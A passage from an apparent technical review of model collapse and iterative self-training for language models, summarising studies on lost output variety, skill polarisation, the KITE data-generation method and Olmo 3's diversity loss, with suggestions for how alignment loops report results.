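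Even with a separate seed for each answer, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds. The share of unique sequences stayed high in those three, since incoherent text can be very varied.

Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of one peer-reviewed study of collapse, so some published estimates of how fast models decline may partly reflect this setting. The setting probably doesn't explain the decline in *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, which sampled at a temperature of 0.7, because Liu and Han's models did not collapse at that temperature.

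### Filtering out repetitive text

In October, Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, proposed a filter that measures how much a text repeats itself, without using a model. At each word, it finds the length $\Lambda_i$ of the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared earlier in the text. For a text of $n$ words, the entropy rate is then

$$\hat{H} = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}$$

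In the eight words "bread is best fresh bread is best toasted", each of the first four words is new, so its run has length 1. At the second "bread", the shortest new run is "bread is best toasted", with length 4, and the next three positions give 3, 2 and 1. The lengths add up to 14, so the entropy rate is $24/14 \approx 1.7$ bits per word, compared with 3 bits per word for eight different words.

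Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over six rounds. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. One run chose the 40 at random, another chose the 40 with the highest entropy rate, and a third used a more established filter that keeps the text where the model itself was least certain of the next token.

By the last round, the entropy-rate filter had produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than random choice, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition. The established filter's gains were 7%, 4% and 3%, all of which could be due to chance. But Mitchell ran each version only once, and the significance tests compared documents from the final models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The measures are also close to what the filter selects for, so they were likely to improve.

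In an alignment loop, such a filter could catch visible faults such as the endless goodbyes in Zhang's experiment and the sentence that OPT-6.7B repeated after ISARA. But it would accept a fluent harmful answer or a false explanation of why bread goes stale. It is also unreliable on short texts, which leave little room for repetition. Mitchell calibrated the measure on the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded shorter documents, but many good answers, including most refusals, are only a few sentences long.

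### Differences from an alignment loop

An alignment loop starts from a pretrained model, so unlike the TinyStories models, it doesn't have to relearn language from generated text. Restarting from the base model each round gives only partial protection, because Liu and Han's models also restarted every time and still inherited faults through the generated text.

Sampling error should be a minor problem at the usual scale. With 500 answers per round, 98% of the variance remains after ten rounds, according to the formula from the normal example. Sampling error can't explain how stock refusals spread in only three rounds in *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, which used thousands of prompts. Low sampling temperature and imperfect training are more likely causes, and neither goes away with more answers.

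The benefit of keeping old data carries over best to the seed examples. In the normal example, suppose that every round gives half the weight to the original 64 numbers, as ISARA does with its seeds, and half to 64 newly generated ones. The expected variance then settles at about 98% of the original. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *A Theoretical Perspective* that the proportion of real data affects whether such loops succeed. The case for keeping every earlier batch of generated answers is weaker, because early answers may be worse. I-SHEEP's model did better on AlpacaEval when it trained on the newest batch alone.

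In all of these experiments, the model wrote without real demonstrations in its prompt. Demonstrations bring the same outside examples into every round, which should slow the drift, but no one has measured how much they slow it in a controlled comparison.

Filtering the data can improve on the results of the unfiltered experiments. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that repeated training need not cause collapse if an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, checks the data. Mitchell points out that, with this approach, the model moves towards the verifier's judgments over many rounds, including the mistaken ones. A model that grades its own answers, as in I-SHEEP, isn't an outside verifier.

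A small seed set makes generated data more useful but leaves larger gaps in coverage. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on mixtures of real and generated answers, adding some generated answers helped when there were 1,024 or fewer real ones. With more real answers, it almost always hurt. ISARA uses 64 seeds, half the size of the smallest real set they tested, so generated data probably helps there too. But if one request in 200 calls for a crisis line, 64 randomly chosen seeds have a 73% chance of including no such request. Keeping the same seeds in every round would preserve that gap.

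## Average scores that hide lost skills and lost variety

A model's average score can rise while the model gets worse at some of the tasks being averaged. For example, I-SHEEP's smaller models got better at programming as their factual recall fell. Three studies have looked for losses that the average hides.

Most of the tasks in these studies test reasoning, especially mathematics, rather than values. Researchers can check a mathematics answer against a known result, which they can't do for most advice or refusals. Mathematics may also draw on more separate skills than refusing harmful requests does. The size of the losses may therefore be quite different in an alignment loop, but their causes are more likely to apply there too, because they concern which prompts and answers end up in the training data.

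### More accurate but less varied answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. The first round was ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset's own answers. In each later round, the newest model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and the researchers checked them against the known results and trained the model further. Iterative fine-tuning used only the correct answers, iterative preference training used pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and a third version alternated between the two methods.

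Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, Mistral-7B scored 61.8% after the first round. Its best later score was 68.9% with iterative fine-tuning, 71.0% with preference training and 72.8% with alternation between the two.

Over the same rounds, Mistral's answers became more alike. Wu and colleagues measured variety in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations used. All three fell under every training method, for both correct and wrong answers. Iterative fine-tuning used only answers with the right result, so errors in the data can't easily explain the drop. Sampling may be part of the cause. The models generated answers at a temperature of 0.75, which favours already common answers, and each round reused the same training problems.

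Wu and colleagues also tested whether later models could solve problems that earlier models could not. They took the test problems that a later model got right on its first attempt and the round-one model got wrong, and gave the round-one model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce.

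This test proves little for the common-sense questions, because each has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The result means more for mathematics, where a lucky guess is rare. One published example asks how many grams of crisps someone can eat with 200 calories left for the day, if a 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each. The early models' first choice was 1,050 grams, although some of their other attempts reached the correct answer of 48. A later model gave 48 as its first answer.

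To test transfer, the researchers took the Mistral models trained on GSM8K and gave them harder algebra problems, sorted into five levels. Accuracy on these fell over the rounds of iterative fine-tuning and of alternation, but rose with preference training. Wu and colleagues argue that even this rise hides a loss, because the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. They measure the gap as

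$$\frac{\text{accuracy at level 1} - \text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}$$

They say the gain came with a loss on harder problems, but this measure can't show that. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% at level 1 and from 10% to 11% at level 5, the relative gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.78 even though the model had improved at both levels.

Poor transfer may also be specific to small models. When the researchers ran the alternating version on Llama 2 70B, variety fell again but transfer to harder mathematics improved. They trained this model with a method that uses less compute by updating only a small add-on, so size was not the only difference.

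### Strong skills improve and weak ones decline

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) looks at individual skills. Its loop starts with human-written questions and adds 500 synthetic ones in each of five rounds. Every round retrains the same starting model on all the data so far, a common protection against model collapse. In the simplest version, few-shot synthesis, the model is given a few seed questions and writes more like them.

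Few-shot synthesis barely changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average GSM8K score, which went from 78.3% to 78.0%, but the estimates for individual skills changed much more. Skills that were already strong, such as handling data and money, improved, while weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got weaker. The researchers call this a polarisation of competence and report the same pattern on three harder tests.

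#### Diagnosing skills

The estimates come from DINA, a statistical model that education researchers use to estimate which skills a student has mastered. A language model tags every question with the skills it requires. DINA assumes that a model with all of those skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and that a model lacking any of them answers correctly 10% of the time. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the tested model has each skill.

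Suppose three questions require only the scheduling skill, and the model gets one right and two wrong. This result has probability $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ if the model has the skill and $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ if it doesn't. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model has the skill is now 10%.

With many questions, the fixed values of 90% and 10% can make a small change look large. If 100 questions need only scheduling, 48 correct answers put the probability of mastery below 0.1%, and 52 put it above 99.9%. Some of the polarisation may therefore come from the method. Luo and colleagues treat the estimates as a rough guide for generating data rather than as calibrated measurements. Comparing plain accuracy on each skill's questions before and after training would be a useful check. The researchers also compared the starting model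 only with one trained on synthetic data, so training on human-written data might have had a similar effect.

A plausible cause, suggested by Luo and colleagues, is that a model asked to write questions mostly writes ones that need skills it already has. Filtering for correct answers can also tilt the data toward those skills. In Wu and colleagues' loop, a problem that the model solved in 45 of 50 attempts could supply 45 training examples, while one that it solved twice could supply only two. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports this effect in models that handle images and text. Over the rounds, questions that the model always answered correctly took up more of the data and crowded out those it answered correctly one time in four. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of 4 raised the test score by 3.9 points in the first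 round, but no longer helped by the fifth.

### KITE: generating data for weak skills

Luo and colleagues designed KITE (Knowledge-boundary Instruction Tuning via Exploration) to counter polarisation. It builds each round's data in two stages.

In the first, KITE describes the model's weakest skills in words and asks the model to write questions that need them. To avoid stock questions, it makes unlikely tokens more likely. If $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $r(v)$ is its rank, with 1 for the most likely token, KITE samples in proportion to

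$$q(v)\,r(v)^{0.75}$$

The top token's weight stays the same, while the tenth token's rises 5.6-fold. This stage produces 2,000 candidate questions.

In the second, KITE selects 500 questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree. The model answers each question ten times, and a separate model turns the answers into numerical representations. If $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is an answer's weight, which is larger for answers the model considers likely, the uncertainty score simplifies to

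$$U = -\log\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j K_{ij}^2$$

The score is zero if all ten answers are the same and rises as they diverge. KITE drops the fifth of questions with the lowest scores, where the model either knows the answer or is confidently wrong, and the fifth with the highest, which may be too hard for it. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) gives some support for keeping the middle questions. In its experiments, repeated training on very easy problems lowered accuracy, and training on very hard ones made it unstable.

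However, the similarity formula can make rephrasing look like uncertainty. As printed, it measures the distance between two answers relative to the median distance for that question. Ten slightly different wordings of one answer, all equally far apart, would score 0.84, while five copies of one answer and five of a contradictory one would score 0.38.

For every synthetic method in the comparison, a stronger outside model, gpt-5-mini, then checks the answers to the selected questions and corrects any that are wrong. The table shows the percent accuracy of Qwen-3-4B after five rounds. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test academic knowledge and reasoning, and MATH contains competition problems.

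| Training data | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 93.63 | 69.55 | 80.80 | 40.40 | 71.10 |
| Few-shot synthesis | 93.58 | 70.01 | 80.80 | 40.40 | 71.20 |
| Human data only | 94.28 | 70.40 | 81.60 | 41.41 | 71.92 |
| KITE | 95.04 | 71.87 | 82.60 | 41.92 | 72.86 |

KITE had the highest average for all five models tested. The gains are small, and on GPQA the 1.5-point gain is only three questions, a difference the researchers don't count as significant. Few-shot synthesis did worse than human data alone, even though it added 2,500 checked examples to the same data.

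Luo and colleagues argue that gpt-5-mini can't explain KITE's lead, since the other synthetic methods used it too. But how much it helps depends on the questions. KITE looks for questions that the model may get wrong, so gpt-5-mini probably corrects more answers and passes on more of its own knowledge. Counting the corrections for each method would show how much this matters.

Most of KITE's benefit came from targeting weak skills. On Llama-3-8B, the starting model averaged 43.5%, compared with 45.2% after the full method and 43.2% after KITE without the skill diagnosis. In nine rounds of KITE on a 3-billion-parameter model, all four scores rose every round, by smaller and smaller amounts. The researchers did not repeat the skill diagnosis after using KITE, so it is unknown whether the method reversed the polarisation or raised the average in some other way.

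An alignment loop could borrow the idea of generating more data where the model does badly, but it would need a trusted source of corrections. KITE's selection stage could also miss errors the model makes consistently. For example, if a model always answers that the fridge makes bread stale by drying it out, KITE would tend to discard the question because the answers agree.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

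In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, whose developers released a version of the model from each stage. The study covers one pass through the usual stages rather than repeated rounds, but one of those stages is fine-tuning on model-written answers. It compares 13 models of 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. Its four measures of variety cover wording, meaning, contradictions between answers, and the effective number of distinct answers among 16.

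The models belong to three lines that start from the same base model. The Think line is fine-tuned on 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models. The Instruct line continues from the fine-tuned Think model and is trained on answers from a wider range of sources, without the written reasoning. Both lines then go through preference training and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line consists of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

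The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think line lost most of its variety in fine-tuning. In the Instruct line, further fine-tuning on broader data restored some of it, but preference training then removed about as much. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when variety disappears more than how much remains at the end. They attribute the steep early loss to having only two teachers and recommend using more. That is plausible, but the lines also differ in their starting models and in whether the data includes reasoning, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

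RL-Zero's models stayed varied but solved just 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. The RL-Zero models may have stayed varied because training changed them less.

#### Variety lost in the weights

The Think models reason in writing before they answer, which might itself make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points, but the variety of the answers hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety is in the models' weights and that changing the format of the answers can't undo it.

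The paper's statement that variety did not recover on any task is too strong. Its detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. Without reasoning, the final Think model's variety of meaning rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of online posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and roughly doubled on both sets of news summaries. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added variety may be error.

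#### Contested questions

The findings most relevant to alignment come from PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. On these prompts, the variety of meaning in answers fell by 78% for both the Think and Instruct lines. Less variety would be welcome on whether to help someone commit a burglary, but not on how to weigh individual freedom against loyalty to family.

On PRISM, the final Think model's answers had become much more alike in overall meaning, but they contradicted one another slightly more than they supported one another. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the model was expressing several legitimate views or being inconsistent.

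Lost variety also makes repeated sampling less useful. On one set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the final Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. A loop that picks the best of many answers could therefore gain less from each round as its models' answers become less varied, though ALMA's continued use of its initial checkpoints partly protects it.

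### What an alignment loop should report

Evidence on whether behaviour suffers in the same way is mixed. *CapTrack* (2026) examined models after further training on legal and medical material and found that robustness and default behaviours suffered most, more than knowledge did. But Luo and colleagues cite work by Roe and colleagues in which behavioural traits mostly stabilised when a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Developers of a bootstrapping loop would have to measure these effects themselves after every round.

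Evaluations should report each kind of harm separately, along with helpfulness on harmless requests and performance on follow-up questions. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, offers a simple way to summarise such results. It averages the declines across its tests, counting any gain as zero so that gains can't cancel losses, and reports the largest single decline alongside that average.

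An unchanged score can also hide changes in the results for individual prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 250 prompts in two successive rounds, the same 20 may be failing, or 15 may have stopped failing while 15 others started. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts changes in both directions. For multiple-choice tests, it subtracts the changes that guessing would produce. With four options and 80% accuracy before and after, about 1.3% of questions should go from right to wrong by chance. For written answers, a developer could run each prompt several times, because the same model may answer differently on each attempt.

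A developer should report variety in wording separately from variety in meaning, counting only acceptable answers and using the same temperature every round. On contested questions, people or a judge should also record which positions the answers take, because similarity scores don't show which views have disappeared.

Problems can appear in the training data before they appear in the model's scores. For each kind of request, a developer could report how many prompts the model wrote, how many answers passed the filter and how many an outside model corrected. If the share of prompts about self-harm fell, for example, that would be a reason to add some before the next round. Testing the model on kinds of requests that weren't in the seeds would show whether the improvement transfers. Giving the first model many attempts at the same tests would help show whether later rounds added abilities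 it didn't already have.

Breaking scores down this way requires large test sets. Suppose a developer tests 14 kinds of harm with 50 prompts each, and the true rate of harmful responses is 10% for every kind in both rounds. By chance alone, the rate for the worst-affected kind would appear to rise by about 10 percentage points. Developers should therefore retest the largest apparent decline in performance on new prompts before treating it as real.
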